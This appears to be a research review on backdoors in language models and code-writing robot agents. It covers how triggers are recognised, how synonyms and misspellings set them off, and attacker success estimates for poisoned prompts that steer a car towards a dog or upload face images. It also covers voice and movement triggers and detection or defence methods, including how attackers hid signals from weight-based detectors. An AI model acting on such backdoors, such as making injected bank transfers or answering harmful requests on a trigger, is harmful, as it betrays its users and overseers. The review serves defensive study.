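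Without patching, the attack succeeded on 73% of the prompts (22 of 30). Replacing the output of the MLP's last step in layers 18 to 21 lowered the success rate to 3% (1 of 30). Replacing one part of the attention mechanism never lowered it below 47%, at any depth. The trigger's effect on the answer therefore passed mainly through the MLPs in the middle and later layers of this 28-layer model. Patching a different step of the MLP had a smaller effect, although Lelle had suspected that step because its weights changed most during poisoning. The experiment compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned one.

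A model may recognize a trigger in a different place from where the trigger changes its answer. Two studies from Inria, a French research institute, examine recognition more directly. They use Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training. One trigger of three Latin words switches the model's output from English to French, and another trigger switches it to German.

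In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They patched internal values between the two in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. At all three sizes, the model's representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced this to layers 3 to 7 of the 32 layers in the 8-billion-weight model. Many attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, gathered information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

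Kulumba and colleagues also rearranged the trigger's three words. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the five other orders worked about 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. When they mixed up the tokens across the words, only 12% of prompts made the model favour French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The researchers suggest that the model first assembles each word from its tokens, which have to be in order, and then adds the words together, so the order of the words hardly matters.

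A backdoor like this might tolerate a rearranged phrase better than a misspelled one, though nobody tested misspellings. Scrambling nine tokens is a much larger change than dropping a letter. But a model might recognize the trigger in its first few layers and finish correcting typing errors only later, as the timing in *From Tokens to Words* would allow. The correction could then come too late to activate the backdoor. Those timings come from different models, so this is still a hypothesis.

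Once the model has detected the trigger, the backdoor appears to use some of the same attention heads that the model uses for ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most to each trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued a text naturally in French or German. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. This means the lists shared three to six heads, whereas chance alone would give an index below 0.01.

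Despite this overlap, ordinary French text would not necessarily set off the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues found that, through most of the middle layers, the trigger's signal took a form that a test for French could not detect. The last layer's MLP then converted it into French output and accounted for about 63% of the effect. The early layers therefore seem to determine which inputs count as the trigger, while the shared parts help produce the response. Both studies concern fixed phrases in one family of models, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that other kinds of backdoor may work differently.

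Bullwinkel and colleagues saw another sign of separate processing in their fine-tuned Llama model. The trigger's tokens exchanged information mainly with each other, and little flowed to the rest of the prompt. This separation was weaker in the model that wrote insecure code, because the code still had to answer the user's request. In "go forward slowly", the trigger is part of the request, so a contextual backdoor may show even less separation.

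### How far the findings apply to poisoned prompts

The contextual attack does not change the model's weights, so the model has no stored anchor token of the kind Lelle found. The particular anchors, percentages and layer numbers from studies of backdoors in the weights do not apply to this attack.

Studies that compare in-context learning with fine-tuning offer no simple way to predict the results of one from the other. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. If this also holds for trigger rules, a model with a poisoned prompt should respond to a wider range of synonyms than a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

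An earlier comparison supports that idea less. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) argued in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that previous studies had compared models of different sizes. They tested both methods on the same models, which had 125 million to 30 billion weights, with the same number of examples, and found that the fine-tuned models could also generalize well to unfamiliar kinds of data.

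*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with explicit grammars, which make it easy to check exactly what a model has learned. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. It also brought different models to a similar level, while the results of in-context learning varied widely between models, even within a family. This is a reason for caution about the Jetbot, because if trigger rules behave like these grammars, a newer model given the same poisoned prompt might respond to quite different words from GPT-3.5-turbo.

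None of these three comparisons involved backdoors, and together they leave it uncertain whether poisoned prompts produce broader or narrower backdoors than poisoned weights do.

The general lesson about learned features is better supported, because the GPT-3 experiments found that prompts can also lead a model to use one feature when another fits equally well. The fact that "slower" triggers a contextual backdoor is therefore weak evidence that "take your time" will too. Nor would one synonym's failure to trigger it show that unrelated words are safe.

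Testing the model on commands with words that share only one feature with "slowly", such as its meaning or its ending, would show which feature the model had learned. This can be done without a robot or access to the weights. With an open model, researchers could also use causal patching to check whether the programs depend on the demonstrations as the rule-inference account predicts.

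## Does approximate activation help an attacker who cannot choose the user's words?

Liu and colleagues treat their backdoor's response to synonyms and misspellings as an advantage for the attacker, because the people who command a robot may never say the exact trigger words. The argument has five premises:

1. The attacker plants the backdoor, but someone else gives the commands.
2. People word the same request in different ways.
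3. A backdoor that responds only to the trained words will therefore miss many commands.
4. Approximate activation recovers some of them.
5. The extra activations don't expose the backdoor so early that the attacker loses more than they gain.

The Jetbot tests support the fourth premise. Support for the rest comes mostly from other kinds of system or from assumption.

### Who gives the command

*ConfGuard* (2025), a study of backdoor detection, divides backdoor attacks on language models by who triggers them. In traditional attacks, the attacker triggers the backdoor, while in more recent ones, ordinary users trigger it with common words and are also its victims. The contextual attack belongs to the newer group.

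The attacker may not need the passenger to say particular words at all. If ordinary programs called the planted function anyway, it would check for the dog whatever the passenger said. Requiring trigger words keeps the call out of most programs, which makes the attack harder to notice. The attacker therefore relies on the passenger's wording partly to keep the attack hidden, and a backdoor that fires on more words is somewhat easier to notice.

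### How much people vary their wording

Liu and colleagues collected no commands from real passengers, so their driving tests offer no evidence for the second premise.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in three collections of chatbot conversations. "Explain" appeared in 5.3% to 5.7% of exchanges, "summarize" in 0.7% to 2.3% and "translate" in 0.6% to 2.2%. At these rates, a backdoor tied to one common instruction word would usually stay off.

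Robot commands cover a much narrower range of requests than chat does, so "put" is probably far more common in a kitchen than "explain" is in chat. People may also reuse wording that works. A passenger who finds that "slowly" works has little reason to try "at a gentle pace". One person's commands would then vary less, but the differences between people would remain.

### When the trigger is already a common word

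An attacker can also avoid the problem of varied wording by choosing an exact trigger that people often say. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) studies backdoors in the script that formats a conversation before a language model reads it. The paper's criteria for a trigger are prevalence, meaning how often the intended victims use the phrase unprompted, and specificity, meaning how rarely it fires on anyone else. One of its examples is a request for a precise answer. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes other recent attacks that use everyday words, or ordinary requests about the length or language of an answer. These attacks target language models and software agents.

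For the contextual attack on the household robot, Liu and colleagues already used three trigger words, "put", "give" and "set", which must cover many requests to move things around. A backdoor that also responded to "place" would catch some more commands, but probably not many. The commands it still missed would mostly be requests for something else, such as washing a mug or throwing away a lime, and responding to more synonyms of "put" would not catch those.

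Adverbs such as "slowly" support the argument better, because a passenger can leave them out or replace them with a whole phrase. Approximate activation helps the attacker most when users often make a request but rarely use the same word for it.

### An example with invented frequencies

Suppose that 40% of the commands to a car contain a trained trigger word, 25% contain an untrained synonym, 5% contain a misspelling and 30% contain something else. These shares are invented. The attack success rates come from the Jetbot, at 95% for trained words, 80% for the two other words and 83% for misspellings. Leaving out the last group of commands, the expected rate is:

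0.40 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.05 × 83% = 38% + 20% + 4% = 62%

A backdoor that responded only to the trained words would reach 38%. The commands in the last group could add 0 to 30 percentage points. They would add 2 or 3 if they set off the backdoor about as often as commands with no trigger word did in the main experiments (6.7% to 10.9%).

The Jetbot rates already include the visual trigger, because the picture was in place in every run and a run counted as a success only if the car misbehaved. The 62% is therefore the chance of harm per command on a road with the picture in place, and multiplying it by the detector's success rate would count the detector twice. The success rate across all trips is 62% times the share of trips that pass the picture. If that share is one in twenty, the attack succeeds on about 3.1% of trips with approximate activation and 1.9% without it.

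The result depends heavily on the invented shares. The table keeps the Jetbot rates and changes only how people talk. It again leaves out any activations from the "something else" group.

| Wording (invented) | Trained word (%) | Synonym (%) | Misspelling (%) | Something else (%) | Success, trained words only (%) | Success with approximate activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 80 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 76 | 86 |
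| Mixed | 40 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 38 | 62 |
| Varied | 10 | 30 | 5 | 55 | 10 | 38 |
| Very varied | 5 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 5 | 17 |

More varied wording doesn't always make approximate activation more useful. The gain is 10 points when nearly everyone uses a trained word, rises to 28 when many people use a close substitute, and falls to 12 when most people say something quite different. The gain depends on how many commands use a close substitute for a trained word, and nobody has measured that for any robot.

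Errors in the Jetbot rates matter less, provided that people use synonyms like those in the test. If the 80% comes from 40 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90%. Across that interval, the 62% total in the mixed case would vary only between 58% and 65%. But the test covered only "slower" and "tardily". If the synonyms passengers actually use worked 30% of the time, the total would be about 50%.

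Misspellings contribute little in any of these cases, and for spoken commands they may hardly matter. A speech recognizer writes out words it knows, so it will seldom produce "sloly", but it can mishear. In the tests in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), an unmodified version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, made 3.5 to 12.5 errors per 100 words, depending on the recordings. A misheard "slowly" might come out as an unrelated word, and the Jetbot tests give no rate for that.

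### One success or many

Some attackers need the backdoor to work only once. Suppose a passenger gives five commands within sight of the picture, and the attack succeeds or fails independently on each. The chance of at least one success is 91% if the success rate per command is 38%, and 99% if it is 62%, so a patient attacker gains little from the higher rate. Krčo and colleagues make a similar point about a backdoor that adds a payment instruction to a transcript, where one activation may be enough and a lower rate could even help the attacker stay hidden.

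One person's commands aren't independent of each other, though. Someone who always says "ease off" will never set off a backdoor that recognizes only "slowly", however many trips they take. Approximate activation could make the attack work on such people, if it extends to their phrase. It also helps more when each person passes the picture only once, because the attacker then has one chance with each. The argument that approximate activation helps is therefore strongest for an attack on many strangers and weakest for one on a single household over several months.

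### Firing at the wrong time

When a backdoor responds to more words, the model also writes the planted call into more programs that the attacker has no use for. In the driving example, the call does no immediate harm unless a dog is in view, so the dog acts as a second trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to remove backdoors from language models, notes that requiring several triggers at once sharply reduces accidental activation.

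Real dogs can meet that requirement too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car makes 1,000 trips, passing the attacker's picture on 50 of them and a real dog on 20 others, and that the detector treats the two alike. At a success rate of 38%, the attacker gets 19 planned attacks and about 8 accidental ones. At 62%, the attacker gets 31 planned attacks and about 12 accidental ones. Both increase in the same proportion because the same commands prepare the car for the picture and for the dog.

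If investigators find the backdoor after a fixed number of incidents, approximate activation makes the attacks happen sooner but doesn't increase their total. The attacker gains only if speed matters, or if the backdoor can stay in use long enough after detection for the extra attacks to happen. This weakens the fifth premise, even for a highly selective backdoor. Selectivity keeps the planted call out of unrelated programs, but an ordinary dog can still complete the attack after someone says "slower".

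The backdoor also fails to activate when the detector misses the picture, which happened in two of ten runs on the road. The Jetbot's 100% success rate with "slowly" suggests that its camera nearly always found the picture. If it had missed two in ten, the 62% in the example would fall to about 50%, cancelling half of the 24 points gained from approximate activation. An attacker might therefore benefit as much from a picture that is easier to detect as from a backdoor that more words can activate.

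How much an unplanned activation hurts the attacker depends on what the planted code does. One version of the contextual attack wastes computing power without waiting for any object. On an image-editing task, it raised the average running time from about 3 seconds to 12. Every synonym that set it off would cause a delay the user could notice. In the version that uploads images of faces, an unplanned activation helps the attacker, who gets another image while the user sees nothing.

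Zhang and Pei preferred narrower triggers for their tool-using agents. After comparing triggers of one to five words, they used two or three words in their remaining experiments, to balance reliability against accidental activation. Their agents had no visual condition, so only the trigger words limited when the attack activated. The contextual attack can use a looser text trigger because it also requires the object to be visible.

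### Triggers that do not depend on the user's wording

An attacker who can't predict the user's words might use something other than words as the trigger. Three recent studies tried this, though none tested a code-driven agent.

In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2025) triggered the backdoor with a sequence of three movements in the robot's recent history. Their simulated four-legged robots had to find their way out of a room, and the backdoor made them stop. A language model issued the movement commands in JSON, following standing instructions that contained the hidden rule. The attack succeeded in 269 of 270 runs across three models, three robots and three room layouts. In the remaining run, the robot left the room before the researchers introduced the trigger. Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of 270 runs, so a few of the failures counted as successful attacks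 might have happened anyway.

These results show that the models followed the rule once the movements were in the history. Obidov and colleagues inserted the sequence by hand, so the results don't show how often it would occur on its own. The attacker in their scenario must predict where the robot will walk instead of what people will say. If the sequence is rare enough to escape testing, it may also occur too rarely to be useful to the attacker.

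Approximate activation could matter even when the attacker cannot choose the user's words. Obidov and colleagues print example instructions in which the trigger begins with "Turn Clockwise", but the list of permitted actions contains only "turn_left" and "turn_right". If the robot's history used the names on the list, the exact trigger would never occur by itself. The backdoor would fire unaided only if the model treated a right turn as a clockwise one. The researchers tested one fixed sequence and left variations, such as the same moves in any order, for later work.

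Krčo and colleagues made the speaker's voice the trigger. They altered speech recognition models so that ordinary speech from one person produced a false transcript, whatever that person said. For their main target, an actor, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of new recordings with a medium-sized Whisper model and 97.0% with Parakeet, another speech recognizer. It activated on 1.7% and 0% of other people's recordings, respectively. The method worked less well for four other targets, with average success rates of only 50% to 68% on Whisper.

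If the trigger is a person's voice, the attack doesn't depend on the user's words, but similar voices can also activate the backdoor. For the main target, a larger Whisper model raised the success rate from 90.2% to 99.5%, but false activation on the most similar voices also rose, from 2.8% to 7.2%. Similarity didn't fully explain the errors, because some similar voices caused no false activations while a few speakers accounted for many of them. Two language models that take in audio directly were much less selective, producing the attacker's phrase 19% and 26% of the time on one set of recordings without the target.

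The voice backdoor's success also depends on whether later systems act on the altered transcript. In a further test, the altered Whisper model added an instruction to transfer money to 93% of the target's transcripts. When Krčo and colleagues passed those transcripts to four AI assistants in a simulated bank, the assistants made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases. In a robot that takes spoken commands, the attack would similarly have to pass through a speech recognizer, a language model and a program. The attacker would not control when the attack on the chosen victim happens, since the target might speak to the robot at any time.

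The third design, by Zhang and colleagues, puts the trigger in the chat model's own earlier answer. If a certain ordinary word appears in one answer, the model later complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. When the word appeared, the attack succeeded 84% to 100% of the time across four models. But in the main test the word appeared in only 22% to 65% of first answers, even though the researchers had written the questions to draw it out. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of about 22% to 64%.

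Zhang and colleagues argue that the higher figures are the realistic ones, because five hand-picked questions produced the trigger word every time. That is reasonable for their attacker, who asks the questions, but not for one who must wait for a stranger to ask something suitable. In the three collections of chat conversations, the word appeared in only 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges. A model may phrase things more predictably than its many users do, but its wording still depends on what they ask.

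## What approximate triggers mean for detection and defence

Banning known trigger words would leave much of the risk in place. Suppose a carmaker learns that a backdoor in its cars responds to "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully", and makes the cars refuse any command containing those words. On the Jetbot, the attack still succeeded in 80% of runs with "slower" and "tardily". With the invented "mixed" wording used earlier, the ban would lower the attacker's success from 62% of commands to about 24%, but the car would also refuse 40% of its passengers' commands. The 24% is too low, because a passenger whose command with "slowly" has just been refused will probably try "slower". A household robot could hardly ban "put", because so many ordinary commands use it.

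The same tolerance helps a defender who is searching for an unknown trigger. If v out of N candidate words set off the backdoor, and the defender tries them in random order, the average number of tries needed to find one is:

(N + 1) / (v + 1)

A defender who tests 10,000 candidate triggers in random order, without repeats, needs about 5,000 tries on average to find a single working trigger, but only about 900 to find one of ten working variants. This assumes that every variant works every time and that the defender can tell when the backdoor has fired, which is often the harder part.

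### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoors in a language model's weights. The defender needs the model's files but doesn't need to know the trigger or do any further training. The scanner relies on their finding that backdoored models memorize poisoned training examples more strongly than clean examples.

First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with text that is often a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next words. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

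The second step uses a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It passes the resulting fragments from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. In simplified form, it gives each candidate x this score:

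L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A working trigger should lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, produces more predictable text and abandons its normal answer.

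Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

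The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and five of six with an insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though its false positive rate could still be as high as 23%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran only the fixed-sentence test on the clean models, so the code test's false positive rate is unknown. This matters because one of the code test's five detections came from a scrap of program text that looked nothing like the trigger. They interpret the scrap as a kind of approximate trigger, but it might also push a clean model towards insecure code.

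Approximate activation contributed to the fixed-sentence results. In six of the 36 detections, the top candidate did not contain the whole trigger. For two small Gemma models, it was a vertical bar followed by "DEPLOY". For two Llama models, it contained only the trigger's vertical bar, followed by unrelated words. All six candidates set off the backdoor on at least 95% of test prompts. If those backdoors had required the exact trigger, the scanner might have caught only 30 of the 41 models, although its other candidates could still have contained the full phrase.

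Three of the five misses happened because the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's fixed sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments that the second step passed on did not contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. This would remove some of the defender's advantage, but it would also stop synonyms and misspellings from activating the backdoor, which would hurt an attacker who depends on strangers' wording.

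In its summary of the research, Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that take in images.

### When the weights are clean

The scanner would probably miss the contextual backdoor, though neither research team tested this. Liu and colleagues left every weight unchanged, so the model has no memorized poisoned data for the scanner to extract. If a defender scans the model without the poisoned demonstrations in its prompt, no candidate word will set off the attack. A defender can't run the scanner at all on a model such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which customers can reach only through an online service.

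Microsoft describes a language model as weights and the code that runs them, and notes that an attacker can tamper with either. The contextual attack changes neither, but it adds a function to the robot's software. Ordinary software security, such as checking who supplied an update and what it contains, applies to that function no matter which words trigger it.

A defender who can see the prompt does not need to extract memorized text, because the poisoned demonstrations are in the prompt. They may still look harmless, since the planted function has an ordinary name. A more promising approach would be to keep the prompt in place, try many commands and look for unexpected calls in the generated programs.

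### Testing with a list of phrases

Lelle tested a detector of this general kind on the prompt-injection adapters. It uses a probe battery, a fixed list of phrases that might resemble the trigger. The detector puts each phrase p in front of malicious prompts and records r(p), the share that the adapter labels harmless. It then calculates two numbers:

mean = average of r(p) over all the phrases

gap = highest r(p) − mean

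A backdoor that responds to one or two phrases produces a large gap, while one that responds to many also raises the mean. For an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples, the gap was 0.44 and the mean was 0.09. With 50 examples, the gap was 0.68 and the mean was 0.32. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02 and a mean close to zero.

Lelle tried three versions of the battery on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, which had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples each.

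| Phrases in the battery | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Poisoned adapters caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with five other RFC citations | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with no RFC citations | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

The second row shows how approximate activation helps the defender. When Lelle removed the trigger from the list, the detector still separated every poisoned adapter from every clean one, because the other citations shared the anchor token "RFC". When the list had no RFC citations, the detector missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. With that few examples, the attack was unreliable, with average success rates of 31% to 56%.

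The detector flagged no clean adapters in any version, but Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear the same four clean adapters, which guaranteed this result. A fifth clean adapter might have scored higher and been flagged. Lelle acknowledges that four is a small number.

A defender also can't be sure that a list of test phrases will include one close to an unknown trigger. The Llama adapters responded to "per" instead of "RFC", so a list built around technical standards could miss the token that sets off the backdoor. The gap gave no warning for the longer trigger made mostly of common words, which no other group of phrases set off.

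A defender could adapt this method to a code-driven agent without needing the model's weights or a moving robot. They would send the same command with different words in the trigger's place and measure r(p) as the share of programs that contain a particular call. If the backdoor caused the Jetbot's successes with "slower", that word would have been a useful probe for a backdoor planted on "slowly". The planner with ten hand-picked triggers in *MuTRAP* would have failed almost any such test, because it responded to most unrelated words.

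Suspicious results would be hard to recognize. A household robot that calls a function for entering a room after "give" looks odd, but a driving system that calls a slow-down function after "slower" looks correct. The defender could compare the programs with those the same model writes when given clean examples. In the driving case, though, the model might make the same call with either set of examples, so someone would have to read the function.

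### Reading a trigger from the weights

Testing with phrases means running a model that might be dangerous. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the trusted base model the suspect came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base for comparison.

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the change made by fine-tuning, ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes x(k), the token's usual representation at a given layer, and measures how strongly the change acts on it:

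σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

This number alone is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) in the clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

It repeats this across the early layers and reports the token with the highest z, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger", which would give an investigator a good starting point for finding the whole phrase.

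In its main test, the method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The test used two small models and trigger phrases that had not been used to develop the method. When the attacker avoided changing some of the layers that the method reads, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

Better-informed attackers defeated the method. In one set of 16 models, they hid the signal from the layers the method checked, and it recovered no triggers. In a smaller test, the attacker trained two backdoors to suppress the signal. The method found neither trigger, both backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs did not fall.

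The study calls the recovered token a "trigger-equivalent token" because planting one trigger probably makes close variants work as well. If so, an investigator may never know which variant the attacker chose, but finding any of them would confirm the backdoor. The token can also help remove the backdoor. A small edit to the weights, built from the token, succeeded, whereas restoring all the weights that the method had examined to their original values left attack success at 97%.

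None of the models in the study had more than half a billion weights, and they all learned one artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. Backdoors may be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Lelle found that a different weight-based measure separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a model with 7 billion, the same measure scored a poisoned adapter higher than a clean one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The phrase-based detector worked on both sizes with the same threshold.

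A contextual backdoor leaves the model's weights unchanged (ΔW = 0), so a weight-based check would correctly find no modification, but the robot would still run the attacker's code.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues report less success at recovering triggers in a LessWrong post. They tested a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. One of the planted behaviours was answering harmful questions that the model would normally refuse. They tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, and counted how often each produced this behaviour.

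In most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranked around the middle. Two methods that automatically searched for effective inputs never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found general ways around the model's refusals. A third method, which also measured how sharply each token affected the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

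Microsoft's scanner exploits a different kind of tolerance, in which a piece of the trigger can help identify the whole. An unrelated token that gets past a model's refusals may show only that fine-tuning weakened them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that something is odd about these models but hard to identify the trigger. The oddness may be reason enough not to install a model.

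They also argue that a defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, because ordinary models follow many harmless conditional rules, such as replying in Spanish when asked to, and a search for any such rule would produce too many false alarms. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on some of this knowledge, although they say it needs none. Its final step tests for either repetitive answers or insecure code, and they adjusted the scoring for each. Neither test would catch a backdoor that makes a robot throw away a phone. A robot's builder at least knows many of the outcomes to prevent, such as collisions, and can check for them directly.

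### Checks that do not depend on wording

A person can check a program for a backdoor without knowing whether the trigger was "slowly" or "slower". But in the code review by Liu and colleagues, developers caught none of the programs until they could read the planted function, and even then they caught only 65%. An automated tool for finding backdoors in Python flagged only one of 20 programs.

The programs came from the image-pair task, so this is not direct evidence about robots. Liu and colleagues don't mention any clean programs in the test, which leaves the false alarm rate unknown.

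Liu and colleagues think it is often impractical to give developers all the code to review. At the developers' average of 15.4 minutes per program, 20 programs would take over five hours. But a defender would not have to review every program, because the planted function is the same each time. The robot's owner could review each new function once, when it arrives in an update, and let the robot call only approved functions. This would cover every variant of the trigger, but only if reviewers recognized the problem.

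Liu and colleagues also tried filtering prompts and adding clean examples, and these measures helped little.

Monitoring the robot's behaviour did much better. A monitor added to the Jetbot calculates a risk score from the way the car is driving and stops it when the score goes above 50. In 20 test cases, the monitor cut attack success from 95% to 25%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10%, presumably because it sometimes stopped the car unnecessarily. With so few cases, the remaining success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

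The Jetbot's low speed made monitoring easier. In half a second, a car travels about 14 centimetres at 1 km/h and about 7 metres at 50 km/h. The full-size vehicle's own last-moment braking came too late to prevent three of its collisions. Stopping can also be dangerous in traffic. Liu and colleagues add that the monitor covers only certain kinds of attack and that an attacker might compromise it too.

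Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes several more recent systems that check robots' plans and movements against explicit safety rules. Safety Chip translates rules written in ordinary language into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never enter the kitchen while the stove is on". It removes actions that would break a rule and has the robot plan again. Safety Guardrails applies its rules to the robot's current surroundings and repairs unsafe plans. According to the survey, it reduced unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%.

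That is a large reduction, but the survey doesn't report whether the tests included backdoors or how often the system blocked safe plans. A check on the plan alone could also miss the backdoor, as the developers did. In the driving example, the plan is to slow down until the bus appears and then stop, which breaks no safety rule, but the turn towards the dog is inside the function.

Checks closer to the motors would have a better chance of catching the attack. Some systems in the survey calculate a reachable set, which contains every position the robot could reach within a certain time, given its speed and the proposed action. They reject the action if this set includes an unsafe position. If such a check examined each steering and speed command as the planted function issued it, it could block the turn towards the dog whatever the passenger had said. The check would still need the dog's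 position, so a sensor that failed to detect the dog could defeat it. But if the planted function used the same sensor, it might also fail to detect the dog.

Movement checks can't prevent every harm on Liu and colleagues' list. A robot that puts a phone in the bin moves safely, so stopping it would take a rule about phones or bins. The function that sends images of faces to the attacker need not change how the car drives. Huang and colleagues list isolation as one of the defences for robots. It limits what each piece of software can access. A driving function with no network access could not send the images anywhere, regardless of which word triggered it.
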